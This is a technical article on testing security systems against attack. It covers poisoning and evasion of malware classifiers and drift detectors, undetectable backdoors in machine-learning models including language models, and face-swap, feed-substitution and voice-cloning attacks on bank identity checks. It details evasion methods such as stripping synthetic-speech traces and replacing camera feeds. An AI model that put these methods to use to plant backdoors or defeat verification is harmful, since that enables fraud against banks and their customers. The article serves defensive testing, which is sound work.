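Analysts can label only a small fraction of new files, so some products use a drift detector to pick the ones that differ most from the training data. Analysts inspect these files, and the product retrains on them. Attackers can exploit this by submitting harmless files that look unusual enough for the detector to select.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, August 2026) tested attacks on a malware classifier and a drift detector together. To succeed, a malicious file had to be classified as harmless and stay out of the 500 files that the drift detector sent to analysts. The attacker knew 10% of the original training data and built substitute models from it.

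The tests covered two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent. CADE uses a neural network to compress each file's features into a short list of numbers, then measures how far the file lies from the centre of each class. Transcendent measures how typical a file is of its predicted class, based on the file's distance from the boundary between harmless and malicious files.

Larger changes generally helped malware evade the classifier alone, but they could make it easier for CADE to detect, because the changed files no longer looked malicious but didn't resemble ordinary harmless files either. Transcendent was less likely to flag some large changes, because it treats a file far on the harmless side of the boundary as typical even if the file resembles nothing in the training data.

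Planting more files could also make a backdoor less successful. CADE's network must be able to reconstruct files from their compressed form, so it has to keep the planted files distinct from one another. When there are many, they no longer fit near the centre of the harmless class, and the network moves files with the trigger further out. In one set of tests on Windows files, raising the number of planted files from 100 to 1,000 increased their average distance from the centre from 1.15 to 2.33. With a larger network, which had more room, the distance did not increase.

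This gives little reason to rely on a drift detector. The 500 files sent to analysts were 8% of the month's Windows files, and a company could not inspect anywhere near that share of a public feed by hand. Yang, Lie and Papernot also assumed that every new training file came from the attacker, which isolates the effect of poisoning but is unrealistic.

In their backdoor tests with the largest changes to Windows files, the trigger got 96% to 100% of malware past an unpoisoned classifier and 87% to 100% past one poisoned with 100 files. In this case the trigger worked as ordinary evasion, and poisoning added nothing against the classifier. Testers should therefore always try the trigger on a clean model first, as a control.

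### Defences and their gaps

Provenance is a record of where each file and label came from. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* recommends separating public submissions from trusted collections and treating antivirus votes as only one piece of evidence. Provenance records let a company give less weight to unknown sources and find related files after an attack. They don't help much when an attacker has taken over a trusted account, as the spammers did with webmail, or when a trusted supplier has copied its labels from a public service.

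Delaying labels gives antivirus products time to correct their mistakes. A 30-day wait like EMBER2024's should catch some malware that was falsely labeled benign on the first day, though *Weaponizing Ground Truth* does not test its attack against repeated scanning. The delay does not stop a clean-label backdoor, because the planted files are harmless and will have the same label a month later. It also leaves the model a month behind new malware.

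Influence limits restrict how much any file, user or group of similar files can change the model. Nelson and colleagues trained small filters with and without each new email and rejected the email if it caused too many mistakes on 50 test messages. Adding an attack email full of dictionary words reduced the number of legitimate test messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while adding an ordinary spam email reduced it by at most 4.4. The test therefore caught every such attack email without rejecting any ordinary spam. It failed against attacks aimed at a single future email, because that email was not among the test messages.

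A company can also cap the number of near-identical files it trains on, but the cap may have to be very low. With a cap of five copies per target, the attack in the *Weaponizing Ground Truth* experiment would still have succeeded more than half the time. For user reports, Ramachandran and colleagues developed a method that finds compromised accounts by grouping accounts according to their voting behaviour. This method is harder to evade than a limit on each account's votes.

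Outlier removal discards training files that look abnormal. Severi and colleagues found that how well it works depends heavily on the attacker's choice of trigger. Against the version of the attack that had reduced detection to 56%, one method removed all 6,000 planted files and restored detection to 99%, but it also discarded 11,480 genuine harmless files. The same method found only 204 of the 6,000 planted files when the attacker used a stealthier trigger, made from combinations that are common in harmless software. The stealthier trigger was less effective, though, because the detector still caught 83% of the malware carrying it.

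The method worked only when the defenders limited it to the 32 most important features. With all the features, it found about 1% of the planted files. More recent tools have similar trouble with copies that resemble normal files. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, the attack's average success rate was still at least 82% after each of six defences.

The last defence is to compare the new model with an earlier version that is no longer trained. If the two disagree about a file, an analyst can investigate. In the closest published test, Dolejš and colleagues trained three models on separate data and accepted a new file only if all three agreed. The models filtered out 95.6% of the most heavily modified poison, but they also rejected 15.5% of clean files, probably including some of the unfamiliar ones that are most useful for training a detector. The 95.6% does not measure protection against the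 variant that had done the most damage, which was the most lightly modified, with only two added imports.

Comparing a newly trained model with a frozen older one is more useful against a clean-label backdoor after training than before. The frozen model would correctly classify the planted files as harmless and let them into the training data. But when malware carrying the trigger arrives later, the new model may pass it while the frozen one still flags it. The check fails if the trigger also fools the old model, or if the old model already contains the backdoor. As the frozen model ages, real changes in software will also cause more disagreements between the two models, and analysts may start to ignore them. A company that keeps the old model can at least return to it after an incident.

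### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

All these defences assume that the company controls the training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that a dishonest supplier who trains the model can hide a backdoor in it. One of the paper's constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. Someone who can only query the model cannot find the backdoor without breaking the signature scheme.

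For certain learning methods, a supplier can follow the agreed training method on the agreed data and still hide a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, even someone with the finished model's parameters and all its training data provably cannot detect the backdoor.

An outsider who can only add data to a feed has less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considered backdoors whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can teach the model that rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot install it this way. Experiments on four language models matched the theory. The attacker could install an easy rule and the defender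 could recover it, but neither succeeded with a cryptographically hard one.

The proof does not show how the defender could get those examples, and a company that has never seen the trigger has none. It also does not cover attacks that hide information in the planted files themselves, such as the clean-label attack by Severi and colleagues. For the email filter, it is safer to train the model in-house, using random numbers that the company generates itself. If the company buys a finished model, a clean test result cannot rule out a backdoor planted by the supplier.

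## Testing face verification with forged and substituted video

An attacker who opens a bank account with a stolen identity has to pass as its owner at several steps in a row. A tester who records only whether the account was opened can't tell which step stopped an attack, or which later steps would have let it through.

### From document to decision

NIST's *Identity Proofing Overview* describes a common workflow for a remote check with no staff present. The service collects identity documents and any other details it needs, checks that they are genuine, and then checks that they belong to the applicant. The bank's app does this in five steps.

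| Step | What the product checks | Attacks that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Whether the document is genuine and physically present | Forged or altered documents, digital copies |
| Selfie | Whether the picture comes from the phone's camera | Feed substitution |
| Liveness check | Whether a living person is present | Photos, screens, masks, face swaps |
| Face match | Whether the selfie matches the document photo | Look-alikes, face swaps, morphs, adversarial patterns |
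| Decision | Whether the combined results are good enough | Repeated tries under new identities |

A fraud group with a genuine stolen document passes the first step without any forgery. It then has to imitate the victim's face, usually with a face swap, which replaces the face in a video with another person's but keeps the original expressions and movements. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes a typical sequence in which attackers steal or forge a document, make face-swapped media to match it, and feed that media into the liveness check. They also vary their devices and network addresses so that the applications look unrelated.

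### How liveness checks work

A passive liveness check examines an ordinary selfie or short video and doesn't require the customer to do anything extra. Its model is trained to detect signs that the camera is pointed at a forgery, such as the texture of paper, the pixel pattern of a screen or the edge of a mask.

In an active check, the app asks the customer to do something, such as blink or turn their head. If the app picks the request at random, a recording made in advance will probably show the wrong movement. A live face swap is harder to stop this way, because the attacker can turn their own head and the swapped face will turn with it. The product then has to detect the swap from delays and visual faults.

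A light-reflection check makes the phone's screen flash a random series of colours and looks for the same colours reflected from the face. Light falls differently on a nose and a cheek, so a flat photo reflects it in the wrong pattern. If the app shows five flashes and picks each from four colours, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible series, so a recorded video has about a 0.1% chance of containing the right one. But an attacker who controls the phone can read the colours from the screen and tint the video to match. The tint has to keep time with the flashes and vary across the face as real reflected light would. Strong daylight overpowers the light from the screen, which makes the check harder for genuine customers to pass.

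### Why feed substitution is different

Photos, screens and masks leave traces because a real camera has to film them. Feed substitution can avoid these traces by replacing the camera's feed with another video. For example, an attacker might use an unedited video of the victim from a video call. It shows a living person with real skin and depth, so a passive check that looks for paper, screens and masks may find nothing wrong. The face match will also succeed because the face is the victim's.

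A liveness check still helps because the substituted video has to pass it. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, part of the SP 800-63-4 identity guidelines, makes this point but concludes that such checks cannot handle every case. The product also needs evidence of where the video came from.

The World Economic Forum's study found three ways of replacing the feed. Four of the eight tools it evaluated intercepted the app's request for camera pictures. Three installed a virtual camera, which the operating system presents to every app as a real one. The last combined a virtual environment with copied or overlaid video. Each method leaves different traces, so a product can look for several:

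- signs that someone has removed the phone maker's security restrictions, which half of the tools required
- extra, duplicate or recently installed cameras, or a camera that changes during the session
- a delay between a prompt and the response that doesn't fit a person in front of a phone
- flicker, drifting edges or mismatched lighting in the video that reaches the server

The World Economic Forum recommends analysing the video after compression, because compression often makes the faults of a face swap more visible.

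Checks that run on the phone are weak because the attacker owns the phone and can alter the input the app receives. Device attestation helps by having the phone's hardware sign a statement about the state of the device and the app. The bank's server then verifies the signature. Attestation does not stop an attacker who plays the face swap on a good screen and films it with an unmodified phone. The liveness check has to catch that, so a product needs both attestation and a liveness check.

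### What the face-swap and feed-substitution tools can do

The World Economic Forum's researchers collected 17 face-swap tools and eight feed-substitution tools from darknet forums, Telegram and other social media between July 2024 and April 2025. They relied entirely on documentation and websites for the face-swap tools, so the figures below are what the makers advertise.

| Feature | Face-swap tools, out of 17 |
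|---|---|
| Genuine real-time swapping | 5 |
| Real-time swapping with a way to feed it into a live check | 3 |
| Detailed expressions preserved | 6 |
| Better blending in poor light | 2 |
| Built-in voice cloning | 0 |

About 11 of the tools were meant for entertainment or creative work. The two with better blending worked mainly on still or recorded material, which suggests that a light-reflection check would have been hard to pass with most of these tools. An attacker who also needed the victim's voice would have needed a separate tool. The next section covers the problems with cloned voices.

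The feed-substitution tools cost from nothing to about $3,000. Most struggled to keep the video in time with random prompts, and only one partly succeeded. They sometimes got past checks that ran in a web browser but generally failed against checks in an app that also tested for tampering. According to the study, most of the tools had limited ability to defeat modern checks reliably.

Some secondary accounts report the opposite, perhaps partly because the executive summary states that some face-swap tools already deliver live impersonation good enough to undermine remote checks. That claim is based on advertising. The more cautious finding is also only a broad judgement, because the researchers did not try every tool against every commercial product.

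The study is also getting old. Its newest tools date from April 2025, and it predicted that face swaps would become more realistic and feed substitution more common. Testers should assume that attackers have at least these tools. The browser result is still useful because many banks let customers apply through either an app or a website. If only the app is well protected, a fraud group will use the website.

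### Attacks in the field

Field cases show that attackers try these methods but provide little evidence of how often they succeed. Suppose police arrest someone over 38 attempts to pass as 30 people. That is fewer than 1.3 attempts per identity on average, so a limit of three tries per application would have made little difference, but the count doesn't show how many attempts succeeded.

Vendors' attack counts are even harder to interpret. According to the World Economic Forum, iProov, which sells liveness checks, reported a 783% rise in feed-substitution attacks in 2024, and Jumio, another identity company, reported an 88% rise in 2025. These counts can grow because attacks increase, because the vendor gains customers, or because its detection improves. They also leave out attacks the vendor missed.

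### The Homeland Security tests of liveness checks

Controlled tests avoid this problem because the testers know which samples are attacks. The largest recent series is the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which the US Department of Homeland Security ran at its Maryland Test Facility. It had separate tracks for face matching, documents and liveness. For each measure, the organisers set a minimum standard and a stricter goal. They published the results in 2026 without the vendors' names, though several vendors have since identified themselves.

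The liveness track tested 12 passive and six active systems against three classes of presentation attack. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the passive systems met at least the minimum standard for false rejection of genuine users. Only one met the standard for attacks, and two others came close. Of the active systems, two met the standard for false rejection and three met the standard for attacks.

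Only two of the 18 systems met every minimum standard, one passive and one active. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that a third system stopped every attack but exceeded the 5% limit for rejecting genuine users.

| System | Type | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
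| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 6% |

The best passive system beat the best all-round active one on both measures, so asking customers to move doesn't guarantee better security. It also takes time, with transactions averaging 23 seconds on Idemia's system and about 18 on Identy.io's. Paravision says the department also found higher error rates among older users for some active systems. Paravision sells a competing passive system, but the difference is still worth testing for, since some people may find prompts harder to follow.

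Incode, another of the vendors tested, says the published attack rate is for the worst type of attack within the worst class. A system that stopped three types completely but accepted 13% of a fourth would get a published rate of 13%. The published rate can therefore hide a perfect result in another class. According to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*, the vendor Aware reports that its passive system blocked every attack in one class, yet the system missed the standard overall. Worst-case scoring is right for security because attackers will use whatever works, but the tester should keep the separate figures for the engineers.

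A 2024 predecessor of the Rally also found large differences between systems. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, but one system had an error rate of 88% on screens and printed photos, against a median of 2%. These are the cheapest attacks in the bank's threat model, and a buyer who relied on the median would not have known that one product performed so poorly against them.

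None of these results measures feed substitution, because the liveness track tested only presentation attacks.

### Look-alikes, documents and the whole chain

The matching track compared selfies with the photos on identity documents. It used 1,632 volunteers and three phone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of the 16 systems met all the minimum standards and five met all the goals. Three systems rejected more than half of genuine users.

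The organisers also compared people with impostors from similar demographic groups. This made false matches about 11 times as common for the median system, and only seven of the 16 systems kept them to an acceptable rate.

This matters for the fraud group with 200 stolen identities. If random strangers made the group's 600 tries, the expected number of wrong acceptances would be 0.06. If the group gave each identity to a member of similar age, sex and skin tone, and the bank's system behaved like the median one, the expected number would rise to 0.66. This attack needs no forgery, and the liveness check would correctly let the member through because they are a living person in front of a real camera. A tester should therefore include similar-looking volunteers among the impostors.

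Document validation was the weakest step in the process. The Rally tested seven systems on genuine licences from Maryland and California and on forgeries that a Homeland Security laboratory helped to supply. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that six of the seven failed the minimum standard for accepting forgeries, for rejecting genuine documents, or for both. One system rejected over 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of forgeries. The best system accepted only 0.88% of forgeries and rejected 3.15% of genuine documents.

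Each step also rejects some genuine customers, and these rejections add up. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) summarises an earlier Homeland Security evaluation of 3,024 combinations of document, liveness and matching systems. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% met the targets for both security and ease of use. SAIC sells testing and its laboratory runs tests like these, so it benefits if buyers conclude that they need more testing. The figures are still a strong reason to test the combination a bank will use.

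### Genuine customers in poor light

A liveness check that works in the laboratory may reject many customers at home. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive systems on selfies from 634 volunteers. The vendors had set their systems to reject 1% of genuine users. Staff guided the volunteers while pictures were taken in office light and in near-darkness. In another session, volunteers followed on-screen instructions and an app took the picture automatically.

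They judged each system by its worst result across three phones and set a limit of 3%. Seven of the nine systems met it in office light, four with automatic capture, and one in low light. Testing on only one phone could have missed a severe problem. One system rejected no genuine users in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of them on an iPhone 14 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22.

The study measured false rejection and included no attacks. Howard and colleagues point out, however, that a bank that receives many complaints may loosen the check until they stop, because genuine customers vastly outnumber attackers. The looser check accepts more forgeries from all attackers, including those working in perfect light. A tester should ask for the settings used in the live product and measure both attack success and false rejection at those settings.

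### What the standards require

The main international standard for testing liveness checks is ISO/IEC 30107-3. It defines how to test with presentation attacks and how to report the errors, and other bodies decide what error rate is acceptable. NIST's guidelines set these limits for services that check identities remotely:

| What the test measures | Limit |
|---|---|
| False match rate | 1 in 10,000 |
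| False non-match rate | 1 in 100 |
| Presentation attacks accepted | Under 7% |
| Forged documents accepted | 10% |
| Genuine documents rejected | 10% |
| Substituted or forged media accepted | No numerical limit |

Independent laboratories must test the matching and attack-detection algorithms periodically. No demographic group may have a matching error rate more than 25% higher than the overall population's, and the service may not use a different threshold for each group to meet this limit.

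The 7% limit applies to attacks that the whole system accepts as the target person. The Rally's figures cover the liveness check alone, so the two aren't directly comparable.

For a bank, 7% may be far too lenient. Suppose the fraud group has a forgery that succeeds on just under 7% of tries. With three independent tries per application, the group would open about 39 accounts from its 200 identities and make roughly $16,600 at the invented prices used earlier. The tries may not be independent, because a forgery that fails once may keep failing. Even if the second and third tries never helped, the group would open 14 accounts and make $4,000.

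The limits are also fairly lenient towards errors that affect customers. If errors are independent, a product that just met NIST's limits for documents and matching, and whose liveness check rejected 5% of genuine users, would accept about 85% of them at the first attempt (0.90 × 0.99 × 0.95).

To counter feed substitution and forged media, NIST requires controls that increase confidence that the pictures come from a real sensor, such as detection of virtual cameras and modified phones. It recommends device attestation but does not require it. The service must also analyse submitted media for signs of forgery, test that analysis against available forgeries, and record which kinds it tried and how many it missed. Organisations that rely on the service can and should ask for this record, because NIST sets no numerical limit on missed forgeries and a service could comply while still missing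 a large share.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate for ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers presentation attacks, so it is not evidence that a product can detect feed substitution. It also doesn't cover the face match or the document check. A separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers feed substitution.

Even for presentation attacks, a pass applies only to one version of the product, on certain phones, against certain forgeries. Incode's passive system did not meet the Rally's standard for attacks. Within a few months, the company reported passing the highest level of a test by the laboratory iBeta, under the same ISO standard, with no attacks accepted and no genuine users rejected. The results don't contradict each other, because Incode had changed its models in the meantime and the two tests may have used different forgeries. But a buyer's impression of the product would have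 depended heavily on which result they saw.

Some tests are also small. *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) describes one that followed the standard but used only 150 fake and 50 genuine samples from six people, which is too few people to represent a bank's customers. Such tests are small partly because an active check needs a person to respond to it, so testers can't reuse a large collection of old pictures. A later section calculates how many samples a test needs.

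Before relying on a certificate, a tester should get the full report behind it and look for the product version, the phones, the types of forgery, the number of people and the false rejection rate. If the bank's configuration differs in any of these, the tester has to repeat that part of the test.

### Morphs and adversarial patterns

A morph is a picture that blends two people's faces so that both can match it. If an accomplice obtains a passport with a morphed photo, the attacker can use it with their own face. The document check and the liveness check then have no forgery to detect, because the passport is genuine and the face is live.

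A morph can match two people because a face halfway between theirs is similar to both. If two people's faces have a cosine similarity of 0, the lists of numbers representing them point at right angles to each other. A list exactly halfway between them has a similarity of cos 45°, or 0.71, to each. The ArcFace threshold quoted in the first section corresponds to a similarity of about 0.50, so the halfway face would easily match both people. Real morphs blend pictures rather than lists of numbers, so they won't land exactly halfway, but they can miss by a good deal and still match both. Raising the threshold above 0.71 would stop even the ideal morph of these two faces, but it would also reject many more genuine customers. Taking the photo at the passport office is a better remedy, because the applicant can't supply a morph.

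An adversarial pattern is a computed change to a picture that moves the face model's output towards a chosen person. An attacker can print the pattern on glasses or a sticker, but it has to work in different light and at different angles, and the liveness check may detect the object. An attacker who substitutes the video feed can change the pixels directly and avoid both problems. Either way, the attacker needs the face model or a good substitute for it.

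### Separating the forgery from the feed

A tester can find out what the product detects by varying the face and the video source separately. The tester presents volunteers' real faces and face swaps of the same volunteers, each through a real camera and through a substituted feed. The numbers here are invented, for a product with a passive check and 100 tries of each combination.

| Accepted out of 100 | Through the real camera | Through a substituted feed |
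|---|---|---|
| Genuine face | 97 (live person) | 60 (recording) |
| Face swap | 2 (shown on a screen) | 35 |

The product accepts 2% of face swaps when the tester holds a screen up to the camera, but 35% when the tester replaces the camera feed with the swapped video. This means it was mostly detecting the screen rather than the swap, and a tester who used only screens would underestimate how many face swaps it accepts.

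The product also accepts 60 recordings of genuine faces, so its checks on the camera and phone often fail to detect substituted video. A better deepfake detector might reduce the 35 deepfakes accepted, but it would do little about these recordings, because they contain no deepfake. A criminal with a real video of the victim could still get in, so the engineers should improve the camera and phone checks first.

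A recording will usually show the wrong movement for an active check, so the tester can instead have the volunteer respond to the prompts in front of a second camera and substitute that live video. The tester should log which step rejected each attempt. If the liveness check accepts a poor face swap and the face match then rejects it, the overall result looks good, but a better swap might pass both. The tester should also run all the tests through each route the bank offers, including the website and any fallback for customers whose phones don't support the main check.

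## Testing speaker verification with cloned voices

A bank may use speaker verification on its phone line to check that a caller's voice belongs to the customer they claim to be. An attacker with a recording of that customer can now clone their voice, producing synthetic speech that says whatever the attacker wants.

### How a speaker check decides

A speaker check works like the face match described earlier. A neural network converts a speech sample into a list of numbers, called a voiceprint, and the product compares that voiceprint with the one it stored when the customer enrolled.

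Voice ID, a call-centre service from Amazon's AWS, verified callers by their voices until it closed in May 2026. According to AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*, it needed 30 seconds of speech to enrol a customer and, by default, 10 seconds to check one. It also gave a separate score for the risk that the voice was recorded or synthetic, but only if the call centre had switched on fraud detection. A tester should look for settings like this before making any clones.

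That separate score comes from a second model, a spoofing detector, which estimates whether speech is genuine. It does not check whose voice it is, so a stranger speaking in their own voice passes it but fails the speaker check. A good clone passes the speaker check because it reproduces the features measured there, but it may carry traces of the software that made it, which the detector can pick up. The attacker therefore needs a clip that passes both models. If the bank asks callers to repeat a random phrase, the clip must also contain the right words.

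In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a speaker check works alone against cloned voices. They set an open speaker model to accept 0.01% of human impostors, then cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source systems. The model accepted between 43.1% and 82.7% of the clones, depending on the cloning system. They used 20 minutes of each person's speech, far more than many attackers would have, and they did not test a bank's product.

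A tester should count the clips that pass both the speaker check and the detector rather than multiply the two pass rates. Suppose the speaker check accepts 140 of 200 clones and the detector accepts 20. Multiplying 70% by 10% gives 7%, or 14 clips, but the true number could be anywhere from 0 to 20, because the clips that fool the detector may be especially good or especially poor copies of the voice.

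### Replay, cloning and disguise

The simplest attack is replay, in which the attacker plays a recording of the customer. It works best against a product that uses the same phrase at every login. Asking for a random phrase each time stops an ordinary recording, but not a cloned voice that can say the phrase.

Attackers clone voices in two ways. Text-to-speech software reads typed words in the victim's voice, while voice conversion makes the attacker's speech sound like the victim's. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports that some systems need only a few seconds of the victim's speech. A short video on social media may therefore be enough.

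An attacker can also hide the signs of synthesis by making small changes to a cloned voice. Some changes target the detector and others the speaker check, so a tester needs to try both kinds, separately and together.

In an app, the attacker has to use feed substitution to replace the microphone signal. A phone line is easier to attack, because the attacker can play the clone from a computer straight into the call, and the bank has no app on the caller's device to check for tampering.

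### The ASVspoof 5 evaluation

ASVspoof is a series of public contests for spoofing detectors. The fifth had 53 teams and used audiobook recordings that almost 2,000 volunteers had made on their own equipment. The main test contained 138,688 genuine clips and 542,086 forged ones. Its speakers and 16 attack methods did not appear in the training data. Seven of those methods added changes meant to fool the detector, the speaker verification system or both. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) explain in *ASVspoof 5* that the people who made the test forgeries had first tuned them against substitute models, as an attacker preparing a transfer attack would.

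The organisers ranked detectors by cost:

cost = 1.9 × share of genuine speech rejected + share of forged speech accepted

The weight of 1.9 assumes that 5% of clips are forged and that accepting a forgery does ten times as much harm as rejecting a genuine speaker (0.95 ÷ (10 × 0.05)). A detector that accepts everything scores 1, and one that rejects 2% of genuine speech and accepts 4% of forgeries scores 0.078. A bank should set its own weight. If it considers an accepted forgery 100 times as harmful as a rejected genuine speaker, the weight falls to 0.19 and the best threshold becomes stricter.

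When teams could train only on the contest's data, the best entry had a cost of 0.244 and an equal error rate of 8.61%. When they could start from large models already trained on other speech, the best cost fell to 0.075 and the equal error rate to 2.59%. A second track tested speaker checks and detectors together, and its cost also counted real strangers whom the system accepted. The organisers' speaker check had a cost of 0.687 without a detector, and the best combined entry had a cost of 0.076.

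The hardest attack for teams limited to the contest's training data was MaryTTS, an older program that joins pieces of recorded speech. For the other teams, it was YourTTS, a newer cloning model. A tester who used only the latest generators could therefore miss a weakness to an older one.

The ranking also did not reveal a serious fault, because it used the threshold that gave each detector its lowest detection cost on the test data, whereas a product has to set its threshold beforehand. At the threshold the organisers had fixed in advance, the 2.59% system accepted every forgery, because its scores ran from 0 to 1 and the threshold was a negative number on a different scale. Wang and colleagues showed that a simple conversion of the scores largely fixes this. A tester should still ask for error rates at the threshold the product uses, because an equal error rate would not reveal the problem.

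### Later results

Newer detectors do much better on the same test. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), from a company that makes detectors, reports an equal error rate more than 18 times lower than that of the best contest entry, or below 0.15%. The model detected at least 99.9% of clips from 15 of the 16 attacks, including those altered to hide that they were synthetic. The comparison is loose because the contest restricted its entrants' training data. The attacks also date from 2024 or earlier.

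Other recent systems still do better against some attacks than others. The system in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had an overall error rate of 3.60% on ASVspoof 5, but the rate ranged from 0.48% on the easiest attack to 7.74% on YourTTS.

A later contest, WildSpoof 2026, also tested speaker checks and detectors together. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes one entry. Its detector had an error rate of 0.16% on familiar data but did worse on data sets it had not trained on, including ASVspoof 5.

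### Why good detectors fail on new voices and phone lines

A detector learns the traces that particular generators leave in speech, and a new generator may leave different ones. Hong and colleagues trained a detector on their three cloning systems, and its equal error rate was 0.83% on new speakers cloned by the same systems. The rate rose to 24.84% on speech from eight other generators. Many of the failures involved generators that produced natural rhythm and breathing. The second test had only 326 clips, and the recording conditions may also have differed, so the generators may not explain the whole increase.

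Four of the top five ASVspoof 5 entries also did worse on data from outside the contest. Their error rates were 3.3% to 4.3% on a sample of the contest's data and 6.9% to 26.6% on five other data sets. More varied training data helped only partly. The organisers trained another detector on seven combinations of ASVspoof data, and its error rate on a collection called Codecfake never fell below 21%.

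A traditional telephone call carries almost nothing above 4 kHz, so it removes some of the evidence a detector might use. Codecs, the programs that compress speech for transmission, alter what remains. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, found that a simple detector's error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the test speech had passed through codecs absent from training. The error rate of a version that used only the four most stable measurements rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%, mainly because it started higher.

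Some newer codecs rebuild speech with a neural network, much as a voice generator does in its last step, so genuine speech passed through them can carry the same traces as a clone. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that two such codecs, at low data rates, mainly made detectors worse at recognising genuine speech, while a third made forgeries harder to detect. A bank that rejects too many genuine customers may loosen its threshold and let more forgeries through.

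Background noise can be almost as damaging. When Hong and colleagues added noise with a tenth of the power of the speech, their detector's error rate rose from 0.83% to 16.24%. Training on deliberately distorted speech reduced the error rate to 2.55%, so this weakness is easier to fix than the weakness to new generators.

| Change from the familiar test | Detector | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
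| Other data sets | Four leading ASVspoof 5 entries | 3.3–4.3% | 6.9–26.6% |
| New generators | Hong and colleagues | 0.83% | 24.84% |
| Background noise | Hong and colleagues | 0.83% | 16.24% |
| Background noise, after training on distorted speech | Hong and colleagues | 0.53% | 2.55% |
| Unfamiliar codecs | Sukhdeve and colleagues | 9.5% | 23.5% |

The researchers chose a separate threshold for each of these equal error rates. A product uses only one threshold, so on a noisy line it might reject far more customers, or accept far more clones, than the table suggests. The tester should place real calls to the bank's own system, using genuine volunteers and clones on the same lines, and include clones from at least one generator that the detector's supplier has never seen.

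### The 2023 attack on voice logins

In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, Kassis and Hengartner (2023) attacked all the checks at once without querying the target or knowing its parameters. They reasoned that detectors relied on a few obvious differences between human and synthetic speech. Pauses in synthetic speech, for example, were often completely silent, without the breathing and microphone noise found in real speech. They removed such differences from 474 forged clips, chosen for their quality, while changing the voice as little as possible. The process took about four seconds per clip.

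Fourteen detectors accepted between 1.9% and 4.0% of the forged clips before the changes and between 11.6% and 65.8% afterwards. Most of the altered clips still matched the victim's voice, and Amazon's Voice ID accepted 65.3% of them as the victim. Over a telephone line, the most resistant detector, which used a large pretrained speech model called wav2vec 2.0, accepted 6.0% of the altered clips, up from 1.5% of the unaltered ones.

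The study's best-known result is a success rate of up to 99% within six tries. That figure is for the weakest combination of speaker check and detector, and the strongest gave about 10%. Both figures are calculated from single-try results, assuming each try is independent.

Detectors built on large pretrained models, which were the hardest to fool in 2023, are now standard among leading contest entries. Amazon added a spoofing detector to Voice ID after Kassis and Hengartner reported their findings, and later closed the service. Cloning has also become easier. Kassis and Hengartner assumed an attacker with about 15 minutes of the victim's speech, because systems that needed only five seconds were less convincing then. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes several black-box attacks developed since 2023. The 2023 percentages are therefore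 a poor estimate of today's risk, but the test of all the checks together is still a good model for testers.

### What repeated tries do to a low success rate

If a forged attempt passes with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 5% chance per attempt, six attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

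| Attempts | 5% chance each | 1% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 14% | 3% |
| 6 | 26% | 6% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |

The limit in the last row is realistic. For the biometrics it permits, NIST requires a delay of at least 30 seconds between attempts after five consecutive failures, but allows up to 50 failures before the product must disable the biometric. Products that detect presentation attacks well enough may allow 100.

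As with forged selfies, the attempts may not be independent. If each customer's clone either always passes or always fails, an attacker who makes six attempts still gets into only 5% of accounts. An attacker who learns from each failure could get into more than 26%. The tester can measure the actual rate by making six attempts against each volunteer's account, with a fresh clip each time, and counting the accounts that accept at least one.

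As in the selfie example, limiting the number of attempts on each account does little against a group with many victims. If the group had cloned the voices of 200 customers, it could try each account once and expect to get into ten.

### What regulators and banks do now

NIST's current guideline on authentication, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), rules out voice for logins to US government services: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." It allows other biometrics only together with a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone or security key, and users must always have a non-biometric option. The guideline does not bind private banks, but a bank that keeps voice logins should be able to explain why its own customers need less protection.

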